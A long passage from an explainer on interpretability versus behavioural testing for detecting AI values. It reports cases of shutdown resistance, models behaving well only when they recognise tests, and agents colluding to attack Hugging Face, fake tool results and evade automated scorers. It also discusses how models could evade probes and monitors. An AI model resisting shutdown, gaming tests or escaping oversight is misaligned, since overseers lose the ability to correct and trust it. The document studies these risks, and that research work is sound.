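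The team applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and found about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 matter at any position in a text. In one case study, the model reads "The princess lost" and gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. The team searched for the smallest set of parts that could produce "her" and found six. These suggest a neat explanation, in which one path carries forward the information that "princess" is female and another signals that a pronoun is likely after "lost". With only these six parts active, the probability of "her" rises to 0.895.

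A researcher might well have published that circuit, but the probability fell below 0.0005 when the adversarial search chose which of the supposedly irrelevant parts to leave on. The six parts can produce the word, but they don't suppress the other pathways that would produce different words. When the explanation was required to hold up under adversarial choices, the graph grew to 150 parts, and the search could still lower the probability to 0.443. Braun and colleagues believe that most published circuit searches could have the same problem. If so, someone searching for a compact approval circuit may well find one whether or not it is the whole mechanism, and would need to know about the surrounding network to tell.

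The adversarial test may be too demanding, as the team acknowledges, because an adversary can exploit random interference between parts that no real input would combine. The team wants a strict test because explanations of different inputs should fit together. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked whether one might explain a model on every small region of its data and still have no explanation of the whole. If the parts needed for one input don't interfere with the explanation of another, researchers can merge the two explanations and continue with more inputs. Nobody yet knows how much robustness merging requires, and the decomposition still fails when the adversary has more time to search.

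The model also predicts text less accurately when the team switches off its less important parts, wholly or partly. It then does only as well as the original model did after 8 to 27 per cent of its training, depending on how the team switches the parts off.

The same paper tests on a small scale whether this understanding is useful. The researchers edited one part by hand to make the model turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit worked, although they had chosen the example because it looked easy. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, so the map gave no advantage to a developer who has examples of the behaviour they want. A hidden objective is harder to fix by fine-tuning because nobody has those examples, so the emoticon test is a poor guide to how much a map would help there.

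### Does one answer need the whole map?

The strongest criticism of the ambitious position appears in the comments on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The commenter considers two meanings of "full understanding". The first is holding all the detail of a large model in one's head, which no person could do. The second, more modest meaning is being able to answer any specific question about the model, given enough time. But the commenter argues that a perfect answer to even one question requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the network invalidates it, so a person would still have to account for all the detail that the modest goal was meant to avoid.

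This problem affects the search for value circuits at least as much as it affects mapping. If being certain about one answer requires understanding the whole network, a researcher who studies only the part concerned with approval cannot be certain.

One reply is that nobody needs certainty, because a good but incomplete argument about a model's internals might still be far more reliable than a probe or a behavioural test. The commenter had considered this and was less hopeful than before, partly because networks compensate when researchers disable a component. They also wondered why anyone would still call such work ambitious, since researchers doing pragmatic interpretability already settle for useful partial answers, and Google DeepMind's interpretability team has openly moved in that direction. Even so, the commenter likes most of the ambitious projects, wants them in the field's portfolio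 and thinks many of them are more likely than the alternatives to carry over to very different AI systems.

Another commenter defends partial rigour by looking at where each approach stops being useful. Much pragmatic work finds a signal, such as a probe for deception, and then selects or trains models to score better on it. The harder developers optimise for the signal, the more they reward models that hide what it was meant to detect. If developers understood the mechanism better, they could correct the fault at its source, and the signal might be harder to fool. The commenter grants that the research looks very limited today and calls it promising in the sense that it might lead somewhere after ten years of work and a lot of help from AI.

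The higher ceiling is plausible for diagnosis. The nested-list circuit covered a tiny part of a model, yet researchers used it to find a failure they could then confirm. An incomplete map can reveal an unexpected motive in the same way. It is much less useful to a developer who wants to rule out such motives, because one may be in the unmapped part of the model.

### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

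In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of alignment, published *AlgZoo*, a set of very small models for testing whether a whole model can be understood. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and perform simple tasks, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest one that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

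ARC sets a demanding standard for explaining a model: researchers must be able to estimate the model's accuracy from its weights, without running it on examples and counting its mistakes. This is manageable for a model with 10 parameters and a list of two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$. The model's preference for answering "the second position" always has the form $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, with positive coefficients that vary between regions of the input. If the two coefficients were always equal, the model would never be wrong. Where they differ slightly, it makes mistakes in a thin wedge of inputs for which $x_0$ and $x_1$ are nearly the same. ARC calculated that the wedge contains about one input in 13,000, very close to the error rate it measured.

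Checking region by region stops working as models get deeper, because the number of regions grows exponentially. ARC put substantial effort into studying a model with 432 parameters that picks the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. The researchers found several neurons that track the largest number so far, leaving out certain inputs. They understood the idea well enough to hand-build a somewhat larger network that was right 99 per cent of the time. But they still could not deduce the trained model's accuracy as efficiently as they could estimate it by trying random inputs. ARC would regard such an efficient deduction as a major breakthrough.

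By ordinary standards, ARC's researchers know a good deal about that model, and a developer looking for a bad motive may not need to derive an error rate from the weights. But a developer who wants assurance about rare behaviour needs something closer to such a derivation. If a model misbehaves once in a billion prompts, testing it on random prompts will almost certainly miss the problem, while a deduction from the weights might catch it. Large language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*, so ARC considers fully understanding these tiny models practically a prerequisite for fully understanding large ones.

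### Whether automation changes the cost

People must do much of the work of mapping a model. Gao and colleagues spent about a researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, one person would need about 45 working years to map 10,000 behaviours, and a large language model surely has more than that.

Software already automates part of the mapping. Algorithms pick out the components that matter for a task, and language models describe what those components respond to, though the descriptions vary in quality. Braun and colleagues found that their automatic labels had missed that some parts respond to a word's position near the start of a text. They also traced the paths in their case studies by hand, a step they plan to automate next. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues judged that even fully automating the methods of the time would not produce satisfactory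 explanations, because those methods divided networks up badly. Language models have become far more capable since then, but faster labelling doesn't help if the network has been divided into the wrong parts.

Automation also helps more with labelling the whole model than with making sure every label is right. Suppose an AI system labels 10,000 parts and gets 99 per cent of them right. The map would be very useful, but 100 labels would be wrong, and a developer who wants to rule out a hidden objective has to worry about those. Automated work is therefore most valuable when a computer can also check the result, as it can with Braun and colleagues' adversarial removals or ARC's accuracy estimates. Cheaper research labour would also reduce the cost of a targeted search for value circuits, so it doesn't by itself make mapping the better choice.

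## The case for probes, steering and other work on representations

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, a Google DeepMind team explains why it stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and urges other researchers to do the same. The team had found its progress disappointing. SAEs leave errors that show no sign of going away, and networks compensate when researchers disable a component, which makes experimental results harder to interpret. Meanwhile, models had begun to recognise tests and exploit flaws in their training rewards, so researchers could study these problems directly.

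### Starting from a task

The team now begins each project with a "North Star", a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as detecting hidden goals in future systems. Researchers can't test methods on future systems, so they choose a proxy task. For example, they train a current model to have a secret goal and ask colleagues who don't know the goal to find it. A proxy task is good if success would convince you that you had made progress towards the North Star.

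Researchers then start with the simplest methods, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complicated only when those fail. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years, and preferably sooner, because it thinks very capable AI could arrive in two to five years. It calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and would judge it by the same tasks as everything else.

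One of the team's own investigations shows why it starts with simple methods. While solving maths problems in a computer terminal, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would be shut down before it had finished and that it could disable the shutdown script. It sometimes did so, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's reasoning, though a researcher interested in values might have looked for a self-preservation circuit. It found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. This explanation took very little work to test. When the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation doesn't cover every model.

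### What would the circuit add?

Suppose an auditor suspects that an assistant praises bad business plans to please raters. The auditor extracts a direction for expected approval from the model's activations on prompts that differ only in whether a rater is watching. If subtracting this direction makes the assistant point out a plan's fatal flaw, the auditor has evidence that expected approval affects its answers, and a crude way to reduce the effect. Tracing the circuit behind the direction would take far more work and might not change what the developer does next.

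Each success with a probe or a steering vector lowers $p_{\text{matters}}$, the chance that finding the circuit changes a decision. This argument holds whether or not value circuits exist and however hard they are to find, but it requires that the auditor has found the right direction and that the decision doesn't depend on why steering along it works. An audit at Anthropic shows how hard these conditions can be to meet.

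### Steering a model that recognises tests

Anthropic tests its models on "honeypots", invented scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave. In one, the model can delete evidence of its own misconduct before a compliance scan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took no misaligned actions on 100 such prompts, whereas its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved on about 11 per cent. However, more than 80 per cent of the time, Sonnet 4.5's output stated that it seemed to be in a test, so the improvement might only reflect a better ability to spot tests.

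Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to separate these explanations. The researchers collected 14 directions that might represent awareness of a test. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "Fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". Subtracting the model's activations at the end of one prompt from those at the end of the other gives

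$$v = h_{\text{fictional}} - h_{\text{real}}.$$

The researchers then subtracted $\alpha v$ from the activations $x$ at every token while the model worked through the honeypots. They adjusted $\alpha$ by hand, because a small value had no effect and a large one produced gibberish.

All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, at rates of up to 8 to 9 per cent, though most gave rates between 0 and 5 per cent. Ten random SAE features, scaled to the same size as the chosen ones, produced no misaligned actions, which counts against the explanation that any strong enough disturbance makes the model misbehave.

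Google DeepMind uses this audit as its leading example. By its account, a test for alignment had broken, and interpretability researchers fixed it with one pair of prompts and very little understanding of the model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of direction, Neel Nanda says ambitious reverse-engineering was basically useless for this problem.

The detailed results support a more modest claim. The figure of about 8 per cent is the highest rate from any of the 14 directions, and it is still below Sonnet 4's. On 50 prompts that tested whether the model would sabotage research, steering raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent, compared with more than 40 per cent for Sonnet 4. On a test involving financial crimes, the rate stayed at zero. Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests, but that the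 model had also genuinely improved. The simple directions did not clearly beat the SAE either. In 50 longer automated audits, one SAE feature and one direction from a pair of prompts each increased several kinds of concerning behaviour.

A direction may also carry more than its label suggests. Suppose that $v = e + g$, where $e$ represents awareness of a test and $g$ represents a tendency to behave ethically. Then

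$$x - \alpha v = x - \alpha e - \alpha g,$$

and steering would weaken the model's ethics along with its awareness. The experiment would then have caused the misbehaviour it seemed to reveal. The random features don't rule this out, because they were unlikely to contain $g$. Anthropic considers the problem unlikely, since the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the SAE features don't seem to represent ethics, but it cannot exclude it. One of those features has the label "Rationalism and AI safety", which sounds uncomfortably close to the subject. Google DeepMind also doubts that this happened, but raises the possibility only in a footnote.

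Tim Hua, a safety researcher, and his collaborators trained models to act differently in tests and in real use, so they knew what behaviour steering should reveal. When they steered the models during tests, the models showed the behaviour they had learned for real use. This makes it more plausible that steering can reveal how a model would act in real use, though a difference that researchers deliberately trained in may be easier to control than one that arose on its own.

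The audit also leaves open why a model behaves well in tests, which steering can't easily explain. The model might be hiding its intentions from the people watching or, as Anthropic suggests, noticing a test might simply remind it of its ethical principles. Subtracting the direction could increase misbehaviour in both cases, but a developer would want to respond to them differently. Deception would be a reason to distrust all the model's good behaviour, whereas if the model only lacked a reminder, the developer might train it to think about ethics more consistently. Anthropic does not understand the mechanism and suggests that circuit-finding might help. Finding a circuit could therefore change the developer's decision even though researchers already have a direction that works.

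The uncertainty was more obvious with a later model, Claude Opus 4.5. Hua reports that steering it away from awareness of tests made it mention them less but barely changed how often it misbehaved. Anthropic had stopped training on prompts resembling its honeypots and had trained the model to think more carefully about the consequences of its answers. Hua tentatively suggests that Opus 4.5 relied less on the thought of a test as a reminder to behave well. But steering may also have reduced the model's remarks about tests without stopping it from recognising them. Hua would feel better about the result if steering had eliminated the remarks, perhaps by acting on several layers at once. Another researcher replied that even then, steering might only have made the model less willing to say what influenced it.

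### Where sparse autoencoders help

If researchers can specify what they want to detect, they may not need an SAE either. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, tested this on prompts that ask for help with something harmful. They expected an SAE to help on unfamiliar prompts. They reasoned that a probe restricted to a few meaningful features should pick up danger or violence, whereas an ordinary linear probe can use any accidental pattern in its training data.

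They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, using Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, instructions meant to get round a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text, but the task was only something like counting the words. A further 3,850 prompts came from different sources and used jailbreaks that weren't in the training data.

The linear probe scored above 0.999 on these unfamiliar prompts, on a scale where 1 means every harmful prompt ranks above every harmless one and 0.5 is chance. No single SAE feature could even fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts, though the team had predicted it would do better. Training the SAEs further on chat transcripts closed only about half the gap. When the researchers trained a linear probe on the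 SAE's reconstruction of the activations, the score on unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.04 to 0.05, so the SAE was discarding relevant information.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the SAEs, since they had helped to clean the data. In an early version of the dataset, an SAE feature for question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The linear probe would presumably have learned that shortcut, and the team might never have noticed. But Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found that simpler methods could also expose accidental patterns, so this advantage may not be unique to SAEs. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that a more accurate reconstruction may not make an SAE more useful.

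Smith and colleagues mention an exception, work on biology-related misuse in which SAE probes had a slight advantage. The evidence on steering is also disputed. *Methodological disaster zone*, a page from Stanford, cites both AxBench, a comparison in which simple methods beat SAEs, and a reply arguing that SAEs can win. Nanda's rule of thumb is that SAEs work well for generating hypotheses when you don't know what is going on, but lose to probes and steering vectors when you already know the concept. Researchers have used dictionary methods to extract a hidden goal from a model and to find features that indicate whether it can recall facts about a person or thing. An SAE is therefore more useful to an auditor for finding a motive nobody suspected than for checking a suspected one, such as whether the assistant cares about approval.

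The linear probe's success is weaker evidence that a compact mechanism exists. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent and the probe may combine many related concepts. If so, researchers could detect harmful intent almost perfectly even if there were no single mechanism for a circuit search to find. The probe also detects intent in the user's request, which is probably easier than detecting what the model itself is trying to achieve.

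### Directions for character

Persona vectors apply the same tools to the model's own character, such as a tendency to flatter. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training models with human preferences, explains how researchers extract them. They start with a plain-language description of a trait. An automated procedure collects activations from responses that show the trait and from responses that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

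$$v_{\text{trait}} = \overline{h}_{\text{with trait}} - \overline{h}_{\text{without trait}}$$

A developer can track how far the model's activations move along this vector, or subtract it to suppress the trait. This is useful because fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) can accidentally change a model's character. With a vector for flattery, a developer could detect that a new round of training had made the assistant more flattering. The vector would not show whether the assistant was seeking approval or had just picked up a flattering style.

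Follow-up work used the same procedure on the Big Five, a standard set of personality dimensions in psychology. The researchers extracted ten vectors, one for each end of each dimension, and found they could combine vectors to control several traits at once. Other researchers have looked for similar directions for human values such as benevolence and power.

Character can also change much more than a developer intended. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, in a project that Google DeepMind supervised, looked for a way to stop a model learning an unwanted lesson when every training example contains it. Their first ideas failed, including one that removed unwanted concepts from the training updates. What worked was removing them from the activations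 during fine-tuning. For one concept with a direction $v$ of length 1, this means replacing $x$ with

$$x' = x - (v \cdot x)\,v,$$

which leaves nothing along $v$ for the training to build on. The method can prevent emergent misalignment without any change to the training data.

Anthropic found a related pattern when it compared Sonnet 4.5's features before and after the later stages of training. Training appeared to have suppressed representations of misaligned characters the model could otherwise adopt. Together, these findings make it plausible that a few directions can broadly influence a model's behavior. That slightly strengthens the case for value circuits, because researchers could start tracing from those directions. But a developer who can already block the unwanted change has less reason to trace the circuits behind it.

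### Whether the model uses what researchers find

Steering partly addresses the objection that a probe may detect information the network doesn't use. If pushing the network's activations along a direction changes its answer, that direction must be connected to whatever produces the answer. However, a large artificial push may have effects that the direction never has in ordinary operation.

Anthropic checked for this in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 that misbehaved more often. The researchers ran it ten times on each of the 100 honeypots, without steering, and tested whether four SAE features linked to awareness of being tested predicted which of the 1,000 responses would be misaligned. Among responses that didn't mention a test, the features predicted misalignment only slightly better than chance. Most of the variation in the model's behaviour therefore came from something else, even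 though suppressing the same kind of feature could change what it did.

A value circuit is meant to fill this gap by showing what else influences the decision. But a circuit that covers only the effect of these four features would leave the same variation unexplained. To explain more of it, the circuit would have to include the other influences, and it might then no longer be compact.

### When training targets the signal

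Probes become less reliable if developers train a model to avoid triggering them. In the example of the flawed business plan, criticism earned 4 points of approval and praise earned 8. Suppose the developer subtracts 5 points whenever a probe detects flattery. Detected praise now earns 3, less than criticism. But if the model can represent flattery in a way the probe misses, praise earns 8 again. Training rewards that solution more than honesty, and the developer sees only that the probe no longer detects flattery.

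Developers can keep some probes out of training and use them only for audits, but if they repeatedly discard models that fail an audit, they are still selecting for models that pass it, whether for good or bad reasons. Google DeepMind warns about a similar problem with proxy tasks. A lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception. The team therefore tells researchers to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the proxy task but fail at the real goal. Training against a circuit-based detector would create the same pressure to evade it, although evasion might be harder if the detector tracked the whole mechanism.

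### Whether metrics crowd out understanding

Pragmatic work may also stop teaching researchers how models work. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh describes two ways to score research, by how well it explains a model and by how much it improves some measure of safety. Studying internals takes extra effort, and researchers who do it still have to compete on the safety measure with methods that take less. Yogesh expects that, over time, only projects that improve the measure will continue, whether or not anyone learns anything from them.

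Yogesh's example is the natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026. It trains a language model to translate another model's activations into readable text. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which part of an activation led to an explanation, and that the translator may describe things that aren't there. If the text describes a model as suspecting that it is being tested, that description could come from the translator rather than the activation. Yogesh concludes that the method gives no mechanistic understanding and may be unsafe to rely on for monitoring.

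Google DeepMind's partial answer is that a proxy task can test understanding. For example, researchers can use their explanation of a model's behaviour to predict which small change to a prompt will stop it deceiving people, and then try that change. Requiring a method to beat cheaper ones is fair when the aim is to make models safer, since a developer has no reason to pay more for a worse monitor, but it is less fair to work whose uses nobody can foresee.

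Google DeepMind's own examples give the critics some support. Its team encourages researchers to follow their curiosity but recommends checking after about two weeks whether the results help with any objective task. Yet the Sonnet 4.5 steering work began when Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic wondered what would happen if they made the model think it was in real use. Another project Lindsey supervised started from the vague question "What is the Assistant?" and went on for a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers eventually found a direction for the assistant's character that might help models resist jailbreaks. Google DeepMind replies that Lindsey's team has unusually good judgement and early access to new models, where there is more to discover, so other researchers shouldn't expect the same success.

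A commenter on the team's essay raised a more fundamental objection, that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world and might never have developed them if they had considered only plans that would prove useful within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The team accepts that some researchers should do open-ended science, but thinks too many already choose it because they enjoy it.

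*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares the field to Venetian glassmaking, which produced spectacles long before Galileo used Venetian glass to look at the sky. Galileo had no practical reason to point a telescope at Jupiter, but what he saw changed astronomy. A reader objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious but hoped to inform the great scientific debates of his day, and Bau agreed and revised the essay. Bau lists "What is agency?" among the questions that AI now lets scientists investigate, and how a network represents a goal is clearly part of that question.

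That is a reason to search for value circuits even if probes serve auditors better, but funders would then be paying for basic science and should expect to wait. Supporters who promise safer models within ten years have to meet the pragmatic standard. They could meet it by finding a planted goal that prompting, probes and steering had all missed, or by showing whether a model like Sonnet 4.5 behaves well in tests to deceive its testers or because the test reminds it to behave well.

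## The case for testing behaviour instead

People care about an AI system's values because of what the system might do. Suppose one assistant wants approval and another wants to help. If they would act identically in every situation they ever meet, nobody is worse off with one than with the other. If they would act differently in a situation that matters, supporters of behavioural testing think testers should test that situation.

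Behavioural tests also carry over easily from one model to another. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a paper from the research group Palisade, covers more than 100,000 trials on 13 language models from competing companies, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A circuit found in one of these models might not exist in the others. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* argues more generally that whatever you want to do with interpretability, you can probably do better without it.

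### Why there may be no neat mechanism to find

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that neural networks are complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts affect one another through many weak connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following every molecule, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of single neurons. Hendrycks and Hiscott think AI researchers should likewise begin with large-scale patterns.

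Advocates of behavioural testing also argue that advanced models are too large for a short explanation to capture what they do. The weights of such a model take up terabytes, whereas an explanation short enough for a person to keep in mind takes up perhaps a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If that explanation captured what the model does, developers could presumably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation therefore has to leave out the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

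They describe a poor track record. One popular method highlighted the parts of an image that supposedly drove a model's decision, but the highlighted parts barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to a clear pattern until researchers tried a different set of sentences. DeepMind spent months finding components behind one task in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

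The argument about size is stronger against mapping a whole model than against looking for one value. One sentence is enough to state that expected approval influences an assistant's answers, however large the assistant is. The point about unusual cases applies to a value circuit, but it also applies to a thousand test prompts. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, a method of reading and altering patterns of activity across many neurons, and don't recommend relying on behavioural tests. Their essay therefore supports the case for behavioural testing mainly by casting doubt on circuits.

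*The limited upside of interpretability* comes closer to a positive case for testing. It suggests that an advanced agent interacting with its environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation predicts the outcome faster than letting the process run. If so, the best way to learn what the agent will do is to run it in that environment. The essay still allows that coarse descriptions of an agent might support robust predictions in new circumstances. "This assistant seeks approval" is one such description, so even on this view it could be worth checking whether it is true.

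*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) takes a more moderate position. Nanda doubts that any current research will produce highly reliable ways to evaluate or monitor superintelligent systems, and wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence. A sufficiently intelligent system could get round behavioural tests, but interpretability methods also make errors, their results can't be checked against a known right answer, and they can hardly prove that a model contains no deception. Nanda objects to demanding rigour only from behavioural methods, among which he lists honeypots and fine-tuning a model to be more forthcoming or to hold false beliefs that might trick it into revealing itself.

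A commenter on Nanda's essay adds that finding a deceptive model may not be enough, because the finder also has to convince other people, and doubts that evidence from the model's internals would convince them. A transcript of a model breaking its instructions needs much less interpretation than a circuit diagram. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. A developer can make that decision without knowing which components cause the behaviour. Knowing them might help repair the model, but $p_{\text{matters}}$, the chance that a circuit changes the decision, would be low in this case.

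### Testing for self-preservation by changing the instructions

A model's bad behaviour can be enough to decide whether to release it, even if the motive remains unclear. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a 2025 study of Gemini 2.5 Pro's resistance to shutdown, shows how an experiment with prompts can distinguish between two motives.

Gemini received maths problems one at a time by calling a command, and had to submit all its answers at the end. On the third call, it saw a warning that the next call would shut down its machine. Making that call meant failing the task. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if Gemini made the call immediately, so saving its work first counted as non-compliance. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times.

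| Version | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Gemini must comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Complying takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| As above, and a newer model will replace Gemini, which will be wiped | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

If a model resists shutdown in order to finish its task, it should stop resisting once it knows that shutdown matters more, or once the task is done. If it resists in order to survive, it still has a reason to resist in both cases, and more reason if someone is about to wipe it. The results fit the first explanation much better. Google DeepMind wrote the clarified instructions for Gemini, but they also worked on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

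A thousand runs without resistance rule out a common problem but not a rare one. If Gemini resisted in 3 out of 1,000 runs on average, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs. If it resisted once in a million runs, that chance would be 99.9 per cent.

The result also depends on the wording. In *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models*, Palisade told models in its most explicit prompt that allowing shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Clearer prompts reduced resistance, but OpenAI's reasoning models often still resisted. In Google DeepMind's set-up, Palisade's prompts worked less well than Google DeepMind's own. Palisade's larger study found, surprisingly, that models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message.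 Google DeepMind concludes that a strong drive to survive is unlikely, but that this environment is too noisy to measure a mild preference for survival.

Some commenters thought the study had tested the wrong thing. One was interested in instrumental convergence, the tendency of many different goals to make the same intermediate steps useful. An agent that wants to finish almost any task has a reason to avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. On this view, the clearer instruction suppressed one result of that reasoning but not the reasoning itself. It would not stop the same model from reporting its user to the government, for example, if that served its task.

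A defender of the study replied that a goal a model takes from its instructions differs greatly from one it carries between situations. If a standing instruction to allow shutdown works, developers can control the first kind, which makes the model a dangerous tool rather than a dangerous agent. The critic thought this difference mattered less, because a model could work out anew in each session that shutdown would interfere with its task. They disagree mainly about whether developers can reliably set a model's goals and limits in plain language, which one set of maths problems can't settle.

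Further behavioural experiments could narrow the disagreement. One commenter suggested fine-tuning a model to have a goal, then testing whether it resists shutdown when no instruction conflicts with shutting down. Another pointed to Anthropic research that seems to show models resisting even without an assigned goal. A third proposed comparing a model's internals on prompts with and without an instruction to refuse shutdown, to see whether the instruction activates a direction for avoiding shutdown. Prompts alone cannot show whether a clear instruction removes a tendency to resist shutdown or merely outweighs it.

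### Inferring a motive from what agents wrote

Prompt experiments require a model that researchers can run again. METR, which evaluates AI systems, could not rerun the main model when it investigated why OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts), and on more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

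The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an AI to break into software through a specific vulnerability and retrieve a hidden string. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of these joined the attack.

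The agents already knew how to work out the flag for any task, but they held back because they believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up this check. Given what the agents believed, they had little reason to steal the answers, but details of the scorer could have shown them how to fool it.

What the agents wrote broadly fits this explanation. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. But 89 also mentioned finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts, which was the main motive for about 30. METR didn't have time to check the classifications in detail. Many agents had no clear plan and hoped to find something useful.

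Some agents also ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the others. These sacrifices are weaker evidence of altruism than they first appear, although the agents often mentioned helping "peers" or the "collective" in their reasoning. Many of the volunteers believed that the scorer would reject them anyway because they had already seen the flag. One volunteer reasoned that its "own utility" was perhaps already near zero, so the sacrifice was rational. An agent that cared mostly about its own score could therefore have volunteered too.

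The transcripts are evidence against an innocent misunderstanding. In the samples METR examined, agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and METR found no agent that had concluded the attack was intended. One decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it, and no agent tried to alert a human. The agents frequently reasoned about evading automated checks but only rarely, and weakly, about hiding from people.

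METR could not test its explanation the way Google DeepMind had tested its own. OpenAI had deactivated the main model, so METR couldn't check whether new agents would still attack if told that no scorer would read their transcripts. It also couldn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour, because that was outside the agreed scope. One researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another.

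The records were not fully reliable either. At least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained tool results that agents had faked, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis, and about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

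How much these gaps matter depends on what OpenAI wants to fix. Removing the impossible tasks would take away the model's immediate reason to cheat. But if training has given the model a general drive to score well, that drive could lead it to cheat on very different tasks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find root causes, which would still not require finding a circuit.

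### When a model notices the test

The agents on ExploitGym recognised that they were in an evaluation and attacked a real company anyway, so recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave well, and may even make it behave worse. When Gemini did not comply immediately, it considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 per cent of cases. There were fewer non-compliant runs when the instructions had warned it about shutdown, but the figure among them was 89 per cent. One defender of the Google DeepMind study compared the set-up to an escape room, where a player told that taking the key will end the game naturally looks for a way round the rule.

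The greater danger is that a model hides bad behaviour when it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that awareness of being evaluated rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental training run. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate $b$ when it thinks a situation is real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a fraction $q$ of tests. The tester then measures

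$$b_{\text{test}} = (1-q)\,b.$$

If $b$ is 5 per cent, raising $q$ from 2 to 20.6 per cent lowers the measured rate only from 4.9 to 4.0 per cent. If $q$ were 80 per cent, the tester would measure 1 per cent and miss four-fifths of the problem. On Anthropic's honeypots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it seemed to be in a test more than 80 per cent of the time. A model may also recognise a test without saying so. The formula underestimates how much testing misses if the model most easily recognises the tests that would tempt it most.

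Testers without access to a model's internals can't steer it as Anthropic steered Sonnet 4.5, but they can make their tests more realistic. Gemini's maths problems were trivially easy and the shutdown warning was sudden and dramatic, so a better test might have the request come up during ordinary work. But more capable models may get better at noticing that a test is artificial, and no developer can safely give a model a real chance to do something catastrophic.

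Monitoring real use avoids most of the artificiality of tests and provides far more data. An assistant that has ten million conversations a day would show a one-in-a-million fault about ten times a day. Researchers already survey the values that models express in real conversations. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

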